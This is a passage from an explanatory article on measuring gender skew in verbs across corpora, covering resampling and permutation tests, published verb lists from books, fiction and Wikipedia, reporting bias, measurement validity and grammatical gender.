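1. Draw documents at random until there are as many as in the original collection, returning each one before the next draw. Some documents will appear twice or more, and others not at all.
2. Recount every verb's subjects and the totals, and recalculate the log ratios.
3. Repeat this 1,000 times.
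4. For each verb, take the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

Suppose 400 of the 600 women who weep in the invented collection come from one file, an author's collected novels. About 37% of the resampled collections lack that file, and in those the rate ratio drops to about 1.3. When the file appears two or three times, the ratio rises to about 7 or 9. The interval for "weep" then runs from roughly 1.3 to 9 instead of from 3.5 to 4.6, so the verb no longer passes the twofold rule.

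Resampling can change conclusions in real collections too. Gries (2022), in *Toward more careful corpus statistics*, compared "give" and "given", which occur 444 and 365 times in a million words of British English. Their intervals didn't overlap when he resampled individual words (405–484 and 327–401), but they did when he resampled the corpus's 500 files. He then ranked verbs by how strongly they are associated with the construction in "give someone something", a ranking of the same general kind as a gendered verb list. He found that even minor changes in the mix of texts could alter the ranking considerably.

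Nobody can resample books from the data Hoyle and colleagues used, because Goldberg and Orwant released counts by year rather than by book. Resampling years would be a rough substitute. It would detect verbs whose skew comes from a few unusual years, but not verbs whose skew comes from a few authors who were in print for decades.

### What the 2019 test shuffles

*Unsupervised Discovery of Gendered Language through Latent-Variable Modeling* tests claims about whole lists of verbs rather than individual verbs. One such claim is that the verbs for women concern the body more often than the verbs for men do. Hoyle and colleagues took the 200 verbs with the largest deviations for each gender and sentiment. They then used an existing resource, which estimates how often each verb has each of 15 senses, such as body, emotion or motion, to calculate how frequent each sense is in the male and female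 lists.

They then applied an unpaired permutation test, which pools the 400 verbs, splits them at random into two groups of 200, and recalculates the difference between the groups. After many repetitions, the p-value is the share of random splits with a difference at least as large as the observed one.

Hoyle and colleagues also applied a Bonferroni correction. When they compared the overall sentiment of the lists, they divided 0.05 by three because they ran one test each for positive, negative and neutral sentiment. For the senses, they mention the correction but not the number of tests. The significance threshold would be 0.0033 if they ran 15 tests, one per sense, and 0.0011 if they ran 45, one per sense under each of the three sentiments.

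The test treats each verb on the lists as one unit, so its p-value measures only how often a random split of these 400 verbs would produce a difference at least this large. It doesn't reflect how much the lists would change with a different sample of books, even if 60 of the 200 verbs on a list would be replaced. The test also gives a verb found in thousands of novels the same weight as one that a single author favored. It counts some evidence twice, since the printed lists contain both "favor" and "favour" for men and both "fall" and "fell" for women.

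The results of a permutation test can depend heavily on what is shuffled. Valentini and colleagues tested occupations by shuffling the gendered words instead, moving words such as "he", "she", "son" and "daughter" between the male and female lists. Only the two most female occupations were significant in this test, while most were significant in their odds-ratio test. They attribute this to their short lists of eight words per gender, arguing that permutation tests need many words to have enough statistical power. The comparison is imperfect because the permutation test used word vectors and the odds-ratio test used counts. The permutation test also assesses whether the result would hold for other gendered words, whereas the odds-ratio test assesses whether it would hold for more sentences about the same words.

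Koplenig (2019), in *A non-parametric significance test to compare corpora*, raises the more fundamental objection that corpora are not random samples. The complete works of Jane Austen, for example, are not a sample of a larger set of novels. He recommends permutation tests to judge whether a difference is too large to be due to chance, without claiming anything about the language as a whole. His unit is a "page" of 250 words. Pages keep neighboring words together, but a character like Matilda can appear on hundreds of them, so the whole book is a safer unit for claims about portrayal.

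Testing the 2019 lists at that level would mean resampling books, building new lists of 200 verbs from each sample, and recalculating the share of body verbs. This would be slow with a model that needs 40 fits per list but easy with log ratios.

### A sensitivity check

Every cut-off is partly arbitrary, so the researcher can try several and report which verbs stay on the list. The next table does this for six verbs that lean female in the invented collection, three of them new. It covers all 24 combinations of three scores (the log ratio, the z-score and the lower end of the 95% interval), four frequency floors (none, 10, 50 and 100 subjects in total) and two list lengths (the top two and the top three verbs).

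| Verb | Male subjects | Female subjects | Rate ratio | z-score | Lower end of interval | Lists that include it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| weep | 300 | 600 | 4 | 21.2 | 3.5 | 21 of 24 |
| giggle | 20 | 60 | 6 | 7.9 | 3.6 | 11 of 24 |
| smile | 4,000 | 3,000 | 1.5 | 16.9 | 1.43 | 10 of 24 |
| say | 57,000 | 33,000 | 1.16 | 21.2 | 1.14 | 10 of 24 |
| embroider | 4 | 16 | 8 | 4.4 | 2.7 | 6 of 24 |
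| swoon | 1 | 5 | 10 | 2.6 | 1.2 | 2 of 24 |

"Weep" is on nearly every list and drops out only when the log ratio ranks rarer verbs above it. "Swoon" appears only when the researcher uses the log ratio with no floor.

"Giggle" and "say" appear on about the same number of lists, but mostly under different rankings. "Giggle" is on most of the lists that rank by the log ratio or the interval, and on none that rank by z-score. Eight of the ten lists that include "say" rank by z-score. The other two use the highest floor, where only three verbs remain and all of them make the list of three. The tally alone hides this difference, so a published check should show which settings put each verb on the list.

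With a real collection, the researcher might use floors of 20, 100 and 500 and lists of 25, 50 and 200 verbs, and add the document resampling described above. Gries cites a proposal by Egbert and Plonsky to keep a word in a vocabulary list if it appears in at least a chosen percentage of the resampled lists, and the same rule would work here. Hoyle and colleagues could have done part of this check with the 40 fits they averaged. Reporting how many fits placed each verb in the top 25 would have shown which entries depend on the penalties.

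## What the verb lists show in human-written text

The table shows some of the 300 verb entries that *Unsupervised Discovery of Gendered Language through Latent-Variable Modeling* lists from parsed books, leaving out those that look like parsing errors. The model's values can be compared only roughly, and only within a list.

| Role and sentiment | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Subject, positive | reward 1.8, prosper 1.7, succeed 1.6, rescue 1.5, win 1.5, protect 1.4 | celebrate 2.4, adore 2.0, marry 1.8, smile 1.8, kiss 1.8, giggle 1.4 |
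| Subject, negative | expel 1.7, murder 1.5, forbid 1.5, kill 1.3, threaten 1.3, fight 1.2 | weep 2.3, scream 2.1, gossip 2.0, scold 1.8, worry 1.8, complain 1.7 |
| Subject, neutral | strike 1.3, own 1.1, pay 1.1, collect 1.1, create 0.9, found 0.8 | spin 1.6, sniff 1.6, dress 1.4, vanish 1.3, clap 1.1, appear 0.9 |
| Object, positive | glorify 2.0, welcome 1.9, reward 1.8, praise 1.7, thank 1.7, honor 1.6 | assure 3.4, woo 3.3, kiss 2.6, marry 2.3, protect 2.1, entertain 2.0 |
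| Object, negative | defeat 2.4, depose 2.3, elect 2.2, bribe 1.8, murder 1.7, kill 1.6 | burn 2.6, violate 2.4, tease 2.3, terrify 2.1, rape 2.0, insult 1.8 |
| Object, neutral | depose 1.8, appoint 1.7, summon 1.7, elect 1.7, excommunicate 1.3, pay 1.2 | burn 1.7, rear 1.5, marry 1.3, visit 1.3, see 1.2, ask 1.0 |

The verbs with male objects include "praise", "elect", "depose" and "defeat", and many of them concern public life. The verbs with female objects include "woo", "marry", "tease" and "frighten". Some uses of "praise" probably refer to God, since "lord" and "god" count as male nouns.

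"Kill", "murder" and "fight" appear on the male lists for both subjects and objects, so the books associate men with being killed as well as with killing, which the subject lists alone don't show. The violent verbs on the female object list are "rape", "violate" and "burn". "Protect" is one of the few verbs that appear on the male list for subjects and the female list for objects.

"Marry" and "kiss" are on the female lists for both roles and on none of the male lists. Because the books mention women less often than men, "kiss" can be more strongly associated with women even if men do more of the kissing.

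Hoyle and colleagues conclude that positive verbs for men tend to suggest virtuosity, as in "gallant" and "inspire", and that those for women seem more trivial, as in "sprightly", "giggle" and "kiss". The tables support this only in part. "Gallant" and "sprightly" come from the adjective lists, and "inspire" appears only among the verbs with male objects, where somebody or something inspires the men. The positive verbs with female subjects also include "champion" and "surpass", which are not trivial.

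### What the tests support

The statistical tests support much less than the lists suggest. When Hoyle and colleagues compared the broad senses of the verbs, verbs with female subjects concerned the body more often than verbs with male subjects. Among verbs with male or female objects, no sense differed significantly between the genders. Adjectives showed more significant differences than verbs, and those describing women concerned the body and the emotions more often than those describing men.

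"Body" probably means something different for adjectives than for verbs. The adjectives for women include many words for looks, such as "beautiful" and "pretty". The verbs with female subjects include "smile", "giggle", "weep" and "faint", which are things a body does. So the verb result is weak evidence that books treat women as something to look at.

The test found no difference for objects, which rules out a strong claim about categories, for instance that people in books do significantly more emotional things to women. Books may still treat men and women differently, because broad senses can hide a contrast that is obvious in the individual verbs. "Elect" and "marry", for example, could both count as social verbs, although "elect" is on the male lists and "marry" is on the female lists.

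The verbs used with men and women also did not differ significantly in sentiment. Among verbs with male objects, 37% were positive and 34% negative, compared with 36% and 35% for female objects. Among verbs with male subjects, 33% were negative, compared with 34% for female subjects. The only significant difference was that adjectives for men were more often neutral. The list that includes "weep", "scream" and "complain" has 25 negative verbs because the researchers asked for 25, so it does not show that books use more negative verbs for women.

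### What recurs in other fiction and film

Other collections show a similar division between verbs of force and verbs of feeling. *Shirtless and Dangerous* (Fast, Vachovsky and Bernstein, 2016) analyzed 1.8 billion words of amateur fiction from the story-sharing website Wattpad. It extracted 42 million verbs whose subject was "he" or "she", 25 million of them with "he", and adjusted for the difference in totals. "Kill" leaned male with odds of 1.5 and "roar" with odds of 4.3. "Scream" leaned female with odds of 2.2 and "squeal" with odds above 10. The exact figures need some caution because the paper gives the odds for "giggle" as 4.9 in one place and 6.7 in another.

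The agreement on "kill", "scream" and "giggle" is useful because the two studies identify gender differently. The lists from books seem to be based mostly on nouns, whereas Fast and colleagues counted only pronouns as subjects. They also compared averages across stories, which makes it harder for one long story to dominate the result.

Gender skew was mostly smaller for whole categories of words than for the most skewed individual words. Paid online workers sorted 2,000 common verbs and adjectives into 16 stereotype categories. Violent words leaned only slightly male (odds of 1.10). Angry words leaned male even less (1.05), partly because "stomp", "huff" and "storm" leaned female. Weak and submissive words leaned female more clearly (1.73 and 1.66). Of the 409 individual words with a significant skew, about 160 were verbs and 250 were adjectives, which fits the finding from books that adjectives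 differ more by gender than verbs do.

A second recurring pattern is that male characters act on female characters somewhat more than the reverse. In *The gender agency gap in fiction writing (1850 to 2010)*, Stuhler (2024) parsed 87,531 works of fiction and extracted clauses in which one character does something to another. Passive clauses such as "B is kissed by A" count as actions by A. The analysis covers 568,302 relationships between a man and a woman who exchange at least five actions. In the average book, men perform 53.6% of the actions in these relationships.

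That gap of 7.2 percentage points is much narrower than the one Gesuato found by reading lines, and it could easily fail to show up in a small collection, as may have happened with Kjellmer's. After adjusting for how important each character is to the plot, Stuhler attributes only about 19% of the gap to men's greater prominence.

Film scripts show a similar pattern, although the measure is more subjective. For *Connotation Frames of Power and Agency in Modern Films* (Sap, Prasetio and colleagues, 2017), online workers judged whether about 2,000 verbs make their subject seem decisive (high agency) or passive (low agency), and whether 1,700 verbs give the subject or the object more power. The researchers then parsed the scene descriptions in 772 scripts and linked the verbs to about 21,000 characters, 34.6% of them women. For each standard deviation increase in high-agency verbs, the odds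 that a character was a woman were about 61% lower, after adjusting for length. For low-agency verbs, the odds were about 32% higher.

Verbs that give the subject less power than the object showed no significant difference. The workers often disagreed on the ratings, and pairs gave the same answer for agency only 51% of the time, but they seldom gave opposite answers. The results held after Sap and colleagues controlled for genre. Because the rated verbs are transitive, "giggle" and "smile" probably contribute little to the result, so the difference in agency seems separate from that in emotional expression.

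### Courtship, marriage and Wikipedia

The verb lists agree most closely on courtship. In Stuhler's data, "court", "woo" and "propose to" are among the most male actions between men and women, while "refuse", "accept" and "reject" are among the most female. "Woo" also has one of the highest values among the books' verbs with female objects. In the film synopses that Xu and colleagues studied, the words around leading characters fell into four main groups for each gender. Three were the same (action, family and career), but the fourth was romance for women and crime for men.

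Words about marriage also lean female in writing about real people. Sun and Peng (2021), in *Men Are Elected, Women Are Married*, collected data on 10,412 celebrities in eight occupations and analyzed 7,854 "Career" and "Personal Life" sections from their Wikipedia articles. A program marked the words that report events, which are usually verbs but include nouns such as "wedding". In writers' career sections, "divorce", "marriage" and "wedding" were among the five events that leaned most female, while the top male events included "argue", "election" and "protest". One elopement appeared under "Career" in the article on the actress Loretta Young but under "Personal Life" in the article on her husband, Grant Withers.

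Such a result could be false if the program missed more events for one gender. In sentences annotated by volunteers, it found 87.1% of the events in women's career descriptions and 89.8% in men's. Sun and Peng therefore tested the 50 most skewed events for each gender. They took sentences in which the program had correctly found an event and made 100 copies of each, 50 with female names and 50 with male names, changing the pronouns to match. They then ran the program on the copies and divided each gender's original count by the share of that gender's copies in which it found the event. If it found "marry" in 80% of the female copies, a count of 80 for women would become 100.

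They made this correction only when the shares for the two genders differed by more than five percentage points, and for most events the gap was not that large. The article describes the share as recall (the proportion of real events that the program finds), which is the right quantity to use, but the printed formula uses precision (the proportion of detections that are correct). Dividing by precision would increase a count that false detections had already made too high.

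The correction also can't reveal events the program misses because editors phrase them differently for women, since all the copies come from sentences in which the program had already found the event. The counts cover every event in a section, whoever took part, so an "arrest" in an actor's career section could be someone else's or part of a film plot. Counting subject and object pairs would separate these cases.

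The marriage finding is well supported, because two earlier studies of Wikipedia reached it using other methods. *It's a Man's Wikipedia?* (2015) found that articles about women focus disproportionately on marriage and divorce. *First Women, Second Sex* (2015) found more sex-related content in women's biographies and more words about thinking in men's.

### What depends on genre and occupation

Even on Wikipedia, the pattern varies by occupation. Words for weddings, marriage or divorce are among the top five female events in the career sections of writers, actors, comedians, podcasters and dancers, but not in those of artists, chefs or musicians. In chefs' personal sections, "wedding" and "divorce" are more associated with men. When Sun and Peng used word vectors to compare the career events, the female events were closer to female words for six occupations but closer to male words for chefs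 and musicians. Some groups are small, with only 39 female musicians and 30 male artists, so the exceptions may be due to chance.

On Wattpad, the gender lean of five of the 16 categories reversed in at least one of the 20 genres. Emotional words leaned slightly female overall but male in six genres, including action, adventure and science fiction. Fast and colleagues found that strong emotions in some of these genres tend to accompany physical fights, which men take part in more often than women. Sexual words leaned male overall but female in four genres. Weak, submissive and frightened words leaned female in every genre.

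The gender lean of "kiss" depends on the collection. It is on the female subject list from the books, but on Wattpad it leans male with odds of 2.4. Fast and colleagues adjusted for the larger number of male pronouns, so that cannot explain the male lean. One possible reason is that many Wattpad romances have a girl as narrator. In those stories, "he kissed me" counts as a male subject, while "I kissed him" isn't counted for either gender. Stuhler also found that men more often do the kissing in relationships between men and women, but those figures are shares of all kisses, so they could be consistent with the female lean in the books.

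The author's gender made little difference on Wattpad. The odds for individual words in stories by men correlated at 0.98 with those in stories by women. A correlation can be that high even if one group exaggerates every difference, but when Fast and colleagues gave a program the counts for all 16 categories, it predicted the author's gender correctly only 53% of the time, barely better than chance.

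In library fiction, the author's gender matters more. Stuhler found that both male and female authors portray men as acting more than women, but in some periods the gap was about three times as large in books by men. In books by authors identified as feminist in recommendation lists, it averaged only 0.6 points. The two studies don't directly conflict because they measure different things. Amateur writers of both sexes could choose the same gendered verbs even if male and female novelists differ in who acts on whom.

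### Change over time

*The Transformation of Gender in English-Language Fiction* (Underwood, Bamman and Lee, 2018) studied 104,000 works, mostly published between 1780 and 2007. For each decade, the researchers trained programs to guess characters' genders from the words attached to them, an average of about 54 words per character. The words included adjectives and possessions as well as verbs, but not obvious clues such as "girlhood". Accuracy fell from about 76% in the mid-19th century to about 66% in the early 21st, where guessing at random would give 50%. The language writers use for male and female characters has therefore become more alike, though it is still far from identical.

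Individual verbs did not all follow this trend. "Felt" leaned female in the 19th century, but the difference shrank and briefly reversed in the 1960s. "Smile" and "laugh" became strongly female in the mid-20th century, while men increasingly grinned and chuckled. Underwood and colleagues found that this division later weakened. "Smile" and "laugh" are on the female list from the parsed books, but that list combines several centuries, so a few decades may account for much of their position on it.

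Different kinds of action also changed at different speeds. The overall gap in Stuhler's data nearly halved between 1850 and 2010, but it widened again for much of the 20th century before falling quickly from the 1970s. For physical actions, the gap reached 19 points in the mid-19th century, or about three actions by men for every two by women. Villainous actions such as killing and abusing skewed almost as strongly toward men around 2000 as in the 1850s. In feelings toward the other sex, women had equal or slightly more agency until the 1940s. Men then moved ahead because writers mentioned such feelings less for both sexes, and the decline was steeper for women.

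Pooling the years can even create a deviation that exists in no single period. Underwood and colleagues found that fiction devoted a smaller share of its description to women in the 1950s than in the 1850s. If a verb was equally common with men and women in both periods but went out of fashion between them, most of its uses would come from the earlier period, when women received more of the description, and the combined count would associate it with women. If the parsed books followed the same trend, this could partly explain why old-fashioned verbs such as "lament" and "scold" are on the female lists. Hoyle and colleagues acknowledge that they ignored genre and change over time.

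### Text from the web

These collections differ from the web text used to train most language models. The British web pages that Herdağdelen and Baroni used date from 2005 to 2007 and contain two billion words, which is old and small by current standards.

A newer study, *The Male Abstraction Bias in Internet Culture and Large Language Models* (Guilbeault and Desikan, 2026), covers far more web text but measures gender indirectly. It scored about 100,000 English words and phrases as more male or more female in 12 language models. Verbs and adverbs leaned more male than nouns. Abstract terms also leaned more male than concrete ones, though the correlation between maleness and concreteness was weak for single words (averaging −0.085). The lists from books look broadly similar, with "succeed", "forbid" and "deprive" for men and "smile", "weep" and "wear" for women. But the study's scores come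 from models, so they can't replace a parsed count.

The balance between the genders may also be different in newer training data. Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026), in *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, examined 2.1 million pairs of instructions and responses used in the post-training of OLMo 3, an open language model. Female nouns and pronouns outnumbered male ones by 7.7%, whereas male nouns in the parsed books outnumber female ones by two to one, so a baseline from the books would be badly wrong for this collection. Despite the slight female majority, most of the 15 occupations they checked appeared mainly with men. They did not count verbs.

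## Whether a deviation is a stereotype

A stereotype is a belief about what women or men are typically like, whereas a deviation is a difference between two rates in a text. Writers' beliefs are one of several possible causes of a deviation.

| Possible cause | Example from the parsed books | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Bodies | "Pregnant" almost always describes women | Compare with biology |
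| Society | "Rape" almost always has a female object | Compare with crime surveys |
| Reporting bias | "Effeminate" describes only men | Compare with people's ratings of the word |
| Genre and period | "Merovingian" leans male | Count each genre and decade separately |
| Mix of nouns | "Depose" leans toward male objects | Count each pair of nouns separately |

Adjectives offer the clearest examples, but the same causes affect verbs. "Become pregnant", for instance, is the fourth most feminine action that Herdağdelen and Baroni found on British web pages.

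Hoyle and colleagues note that the result for "rape" matches what we know about the world. Books that avoided the subject would show a smaller deviation but describe the world less accurately. Similarly, "elect" leans toward male objects, and for most of the period the books cover, law or custom kept women out of nearly all elected offices. Those barriers rested partly on beliefs about women, so a stereotype may help explain why men held these offices, but a historian who writes that voters elected a man need not share that stereotype.

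A text can also exaggerate a real difference. Detecting this requires outside figures, such as the employment statistics that Valentini and colleagues used for occupations. Such figures exist for crimes and elections, but not for how often men and women giggle. Fiction has no real events to count, so every rate reflects what authors chose to write.

The neutral adjectives for men show the effect of genre. They include "Frankish" (1.8), "Merovingian" (1.6) and "Capetian" (1.4), the last two of which are the names of medieval dynasties. These words probably lean male because Google scanned many histories of medieval Europe, not because of a stereotype about men. "Excommunicate" is on the list of verbs with male objects, possibly for a similar reason.

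### Reporting bias

Reporting bias is the gap between how often something happens and how often people write about it. Gordon and Van Durme demonstrated it in *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition* with counts from about a trillion words of web text. "Murdered" occurs 2.8 million times, "breathed" 725,000 times and "hugged" 610,000 times. In the United States in 2006, motorcycles crashed 101,474 times and planes 83 times, yet the web text mentions plane crashes more than twice as often as motorcycle crashes. Gordon and Van Durme argue that people leave out what their readers already know or can infer, and write about what interests them.

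Comparing two genders removes part of this distortion. If writers mention half of all murders and one breath in a billion, whoever is involved, then murders are overrepresented for men and women alike, and the ratio between the genders is still correct. What remains is

rate ratio in the text = rate ratio in life × relative reporting

Relative reporting is how readily writers mention an act by a woman compared with the same act by a man, after allowing for how much they write about each gender overall. In the invented collection, "weep" has a rate ratio of 4. The same counts would result if women wept four times as often as men and writers treated both alike, if women wept twice as often and writers were twice as likely to mention it, or if both wept equally often and writers were four times as likely to mention a woman's weeping.

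What writers choose to mention can even hide a stereotype. If readers expect men not to cry, a novelist may mention a man's tears because they are surprising and leave out a woman's. The belief that crying is feminine would then weaken the measured association between "weep" and women.

Hoyle and colleagues offer "effeminate" as a case of reporting bias, because it describes only men in the books although people judge it highly feminine. The example is debatable because dictionaries define "effeminate" as a word for men who seem feminine, so its meaning alone could explain the result. Still, it shows that a text can use a word mostly for men even though people associate it with femininity.

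Gordon and Van Durme add that reporting bias varies by genre. Sports pages, for example, report more games than crimes. Language models learn from this biased text but don't reproduce its biases exactly. Shwartz and Choi found in *Do Neural Language Models Overcome Reporting Bias?* that models estimate the plausibility of common but seldom mentioned actions better than the text alone would suggest, though they tend to overestimate it for very rare ones.

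### Kings, gods and men in general

Some verbs with male objects, such as "glorify", "appease" and "depose", may reflect the nouns "god", "lord" and "king" more than nouns for men in general. This is an inference, because the published tables don't show which nouns each verb occurred with.

The model's lemma feature corrects for a different mix of nouns, as in the case of "reign", but not for pairs in which the two words behave differently. Suppose a collection contains these object pairs:

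| Noun | All object pairs | Pairs with "depose" | Per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| king | 100,000 | 300 | 300 |
| queen | 50,000 | 50 | 100 |
| other male nouns | 500,000 | 50 | 10 |
| other female nouns | 250,000 | 25 | 10 |

Kings lose their thrones at three times the rate of queens, perhaps because many queens hold the title only by marriage. Among all other nouns, gender makes no difference. Royalty makes up a sixth of the pairs for each gender.

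Without its penalties and hidden sentiment, the model would estimate that "depose" is about 2.3 times as common with male nouns as with female ones, and this ratio would be the same for every pair of nouns. Most of the examples involve royalty, so royal nouns largely determine the ratio applied to other nouns, such as "waiter". Pooling the counts without any lemma feature also gives 2.3.

The real noun pairs are probably even less alike. In Christian books, "God" is the being readers worship, while "goddess" refers to figures from other religions. The model would therefore count some of the praise for God as praise for men.

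Anyone with Goldberg and Orwant's data could test this by calculating the log ratios of "depose" and "glorify" separately for each pair of nouns, or by refitting the model without the nouns for gods and rulers. The remaining nouns, chiefly "man", would supply plenty of data. If "depose" no longer leaned male, it would be on the list because of the nouns for monarchs.

### Checks against human ratings

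Researchers can test whether deviations reflect stereotypes by asking people which words they associate with men and women. They usually compare the answers with the text scores using Spearman's correlation, which measures how similarly two scores rank the same items. It is 1 if the two orders are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

*Unsupervised Discovery of Gendered Language through Latent-Variable Modeling* reports this check for adjectives. The model's scores correlated at 0.59 with a 1975 list that labels 63 adjectives as male or female. The correlation fell to 0.33 for 300 adjectives with graded ratings from two later studies. When Hoyle and colleagues reduced the graded ratings to two labels, the model agreed with 64% of them, compared with about 50% expected by chance. The shorter list probably gave a higher correlation because its cases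 are clearer. Hoyle and colleagues made no such check for verbs.

Herdağdelen and Baroni drew 702 verb phrases describing everyday actions at random and asked online raters to place each on a five-point scale from typically feminine (−2) to typically masculine (2). They dropped phrases with fewer than five ratings and phrases that most raters called meaningless, which left 441. "Become nurse" averaged −2, "resolve problem" 0 and "catch football" 2.

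They compared these ratings with their score from web pages and with a second score from Twitter, based on each poster's gender as guessed from their first name.

| Text score | Correlation with ratings | Area under the curve |
|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 0.27 | 0.64 |
| Twitter | 0.28 | 0.65 |
| Average of the two | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Average, where both lean the same way | 0.47 | 0.76 |

The area under the curve is the probability that the text score ranks a randomly chosen action the raters considered masculine as more masculine than a randomly chosen action they considered feminine. A score unrelated to the ratings would get 0.5, and a perfect one would get 1.

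The study's abstract gives the two figures in the bottom row, 0.47 and 0.76. They cover only about half of the actions, those for which web pages and Twitter lean the same way (231 phrases for the correlation and 205 for the area). This filter is sensible for someone who wants a reliable list, because it doesn't use the ratings. But the filtered figures are little help in judging the method behind verb lists, which concerns the people described in a text rather than its writers. The web score is the closest match to that method, and its correlation with the ratings is only 0.27.

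Errors explain some of the shortfall. The web score is based on the nearest pronoun or name, which is often not the subject, so a parser might do better. The raters also disagreed with one another. On average, a rater gave the majority's answer 44% of the time, compared with 17% expected by chance.

Herdağdelen and Baroni argue that many mismatches reflect different information in the sources rather than mistakes. The ratings record what people believe, web pages record what writers report, and Twitter records what people like to talk about. Raters considered "want revenge" masculine, for example, but women mentioned it more on Twitter. The two text scores correlated at only 0.19. If this explanation is right, counts would measure stereotypes imperfectly even if they contained no errors.

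### A male lean in verbs as a class

A verb list compares verbs with one another, whereas Guilbeault and Desikan used word vectors to compare verbs with nouns. On average across their 12 language models, verbs scored 0.29 standard deviations more male than nouns for entities such as foods and tools. If both groups' scores follow bell curves of similar width, a randomly chosen verb would score more male than a randomly chosen noun of this type about 58% of the time.

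The comparison leaves out nouns for people, so it doesn't simply reflect how often words like "king" and "policeman" appear in the text. Guilbeault and Desikan connect the result to what they call the male abstraction bias, the tendency of abstract words to lean male. On a scale from 1 (abstract) to 5 (concrete), the most feminine tenth of words and phrases averages 3.42 and the most masculine tenth 2.83. Abstractness can't be the whole explanation, because adjectives and event nouns are also fairly abstract but don't lean male. Guilbeault and Desikan suggest that language presents men as more active, though their evidence is correlational.

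Abstractness could still explain part of an individual verb's deviation. Among words for acts of communication, "crying", "singing" and "whisper" lean female, while the more abstract "justify", "condone" and "vindicate" lean male. Comparing "forbid" with equally abstract verbs would show how much of its male lean is not due to abstractness.

A list of verbs ranked by log ratio shows which actions a text associates with each gender, but not whether men act more overall. Each gender's verb rates add up to 100%, so if some verbs have a higher rate for men, others must have a higher rate for women, even if the text uses every verb more often with men.

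That second question needs a baseline from outside the verb counts. Suppose women receive a third of all mentions in a collection but are 30% of the subjects. A verb with 30% female subjects is neutral compared with other verbs but leans slightly male compared with all mentions, with a log ratio of −0.15. Both results are correct, so the researcher has to say which baseline a list uses. The choice matters even more for scores from word vectors. If the average word counts as neutral, the typical verb will look male. Subtracting the average score for verbs corrects this.

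### Measurement without a verdict

Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, distinguish a construct, the abstract thing a researcher wants to know about, from its operationalization, the quantity that stands in for it. One of their examples is COMPAS, a program American courts use to estimate a defendant's risk of reoffending. It counts a new arrest within two years as reoffending, but people can offend without being arrested. In research on verbs, the stereotype is the construct and the deviation is the operationalization. Treating them as the same hides assumptions, for example that writers report women's and men's actions equally readily.

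Jacobs and Wallach divide the question of whether a measure captures its construct into several kinds of validity, which *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) summarizes in a critique of using language models as judges. Verb lists do unevenly on them:

- **Content validity** is whether the measure covers every relevant aspect of the construct. Verb lists miss adjectives, which differ more by gender, and beliefs that take a whole sentence to express.
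- **Convergent validity** is whether the measure correlates with other measures of the same thing. The correlation of 0.27 for verb phrases is weak evidence of this.
- **Hypothesis validity** is whether the results support what researchers already have reason to believe. Here the lists do best, with "kill" for men and "giggle" for women. But this is an easy test to pass by accident, because readers notice the entries that fit and skip "overrun" and "fertilize".
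- **Predictive validity** is whether the measure predicts related outcomes, such as what a language model writes. That requires tests on models.

A separate objection is that many papers on bias in language technology never explain why the behavior they call biased is harmful. *Language (Technology) is Power* (Blodgett et al., 2020) found this in a review of 146 papers. Thirty of them gave the unfair distribution of things like jobs or credit as a motivation, but only four proposed a way to measure or reduce it. The review asks researchers to state what is harmful, in what way, to whom and why. An audit that lists gendered verbs in training text and then warns about hiring software would not meet this standard unless it also tested some of that software.

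Hanna Wallach co-wrote both critiques and the 2019 study of verbs, which suggests that the critiques and the method are compatible. The review by Blodgett and colleagues excluded studies that use language technology to measure social bias in text, and the study of verbs resembles those studies. A statement such as "in these novels, women weep at four times the rate of men" can be true whether or not it describes anything harmful. It can help a historian compare periods or a developer decide which part of a training text to read first.

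*From Language to Country to Valence* (2026), an audit of stereotypes in language models, separates describing a pattern from judging it. Its score measures how consistently a model chooses between a stereotypical answer and its opposite. A five–five split over ten attempts scores 0, and ten identical choices score 1. The paper states that the score doesn't measure which answer the model prefers or whether the preference causes social harm. It also gives the average score expected from random choices, about 0.25, so that readers don't mistake every score above zero for a preference. A verb list could also include a statement of what its score measures and what score chance would produce.

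The descriptive defense works only if the conclusions stay descriptive. Herdağdelen and Baroni make a claim about beliefs when they write in their title that stereotypical actions "can be extracted from Web text", and their ratings give it limited support. Hoyle and colleagues say that the differences they found align with common stereotypes, but their ratings support this only for adjectives.

### People and languages the lists leave out

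The noun list matches each male word with a female one, as do the five word pairs that Guilbeault and Desikan used to define gender. A person the text calls "they" adds to neither the male nor the female count, and a non-binary person it calls "he" adds to the male count. The lists therefore cannot measure how books portray non-binary people. Blodgett and colleagues consider it a harm in itself when a system fails to recognize that a group exists. They also cite research on coreference programs that assume everyone is either male or female, so adding such a program to the pipeline could repeat the problem.

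The male count has the opposite problem, because it includes people whose gender the writer left open. Herdağdelen and Baroni suspect that this is why phrases such as "do what" lean strongly male on British web pages, where "he" sometimes refers to a person of any gender.

Measuring stereotypes requires more care in languages with grammatical gender. The Spanish word for victim, *víctima*, is feminine even when the victim is a man. A program that sorted nouns by grammatical gender would count attacks on men as attacks on women, and appear to confirm a stereotype. Spanish also often drops the subject pronoun, so a count of subjects would miss sentences like "Lloró", which can mean "he wept" or "she wept".

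Counting verbs by the grammatical gender of their nouns would make some verbs seem gendered even in a text that never mentions people. For *On the Relationships Between the Grammatical Genders of Inanimate Nouns* (2020), Williams, Cotterell and colleagues parsed Wikipedia in German, Italian, Polish, Portuguese, Russian and Spanish. In all six languages, they found a statistically significant link between the gender of nouns for things and the verbs that took those nouns as subjects and as direct objects. The links were small, and Williams and colleagues say they do not know whether stereotypes are involved.

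A later study of adjectives suggests that stereotypes have little to do with such deviations. Stanczak, Du and colleagues (2023), in *The Causal Influence of Grammatical Gender on Distributional Semantics*, trained a model to predict the adjectives used with a noun from its gender and a numerical representation of its meaning. They then estimated how much the adjectives would change if only the gender changed. With meaning held constant, the measured link between gender and adjectives in German, Hebrew, Polish, Portuguese and Spanish fell from between 0.24 and 0.55 to less than 0.001. Masculine and feminine nouns take different adjectives mainly because they name different things, as with kings and gods. The same is probably true of verbs, although the study did not test them.

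Xiao and Li (2026) argue in *Estimating Grammatical Gender Directions in Contextual Embeddings under Controlled and Natural Contexts* that recent multilingual work still confuses grammatical gender with social gender. Their examples are EuroGEST, a test of stereotypes in 30 European languages, and a measure of how Spanish texts represent the genders. In languages with grammatical gender, the safest approach for a verb count is to list only nouns for people, sort them by the person's gender, and leave out words like *víctima* that apply to people of any gender.

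## Measuring verb associations in language models

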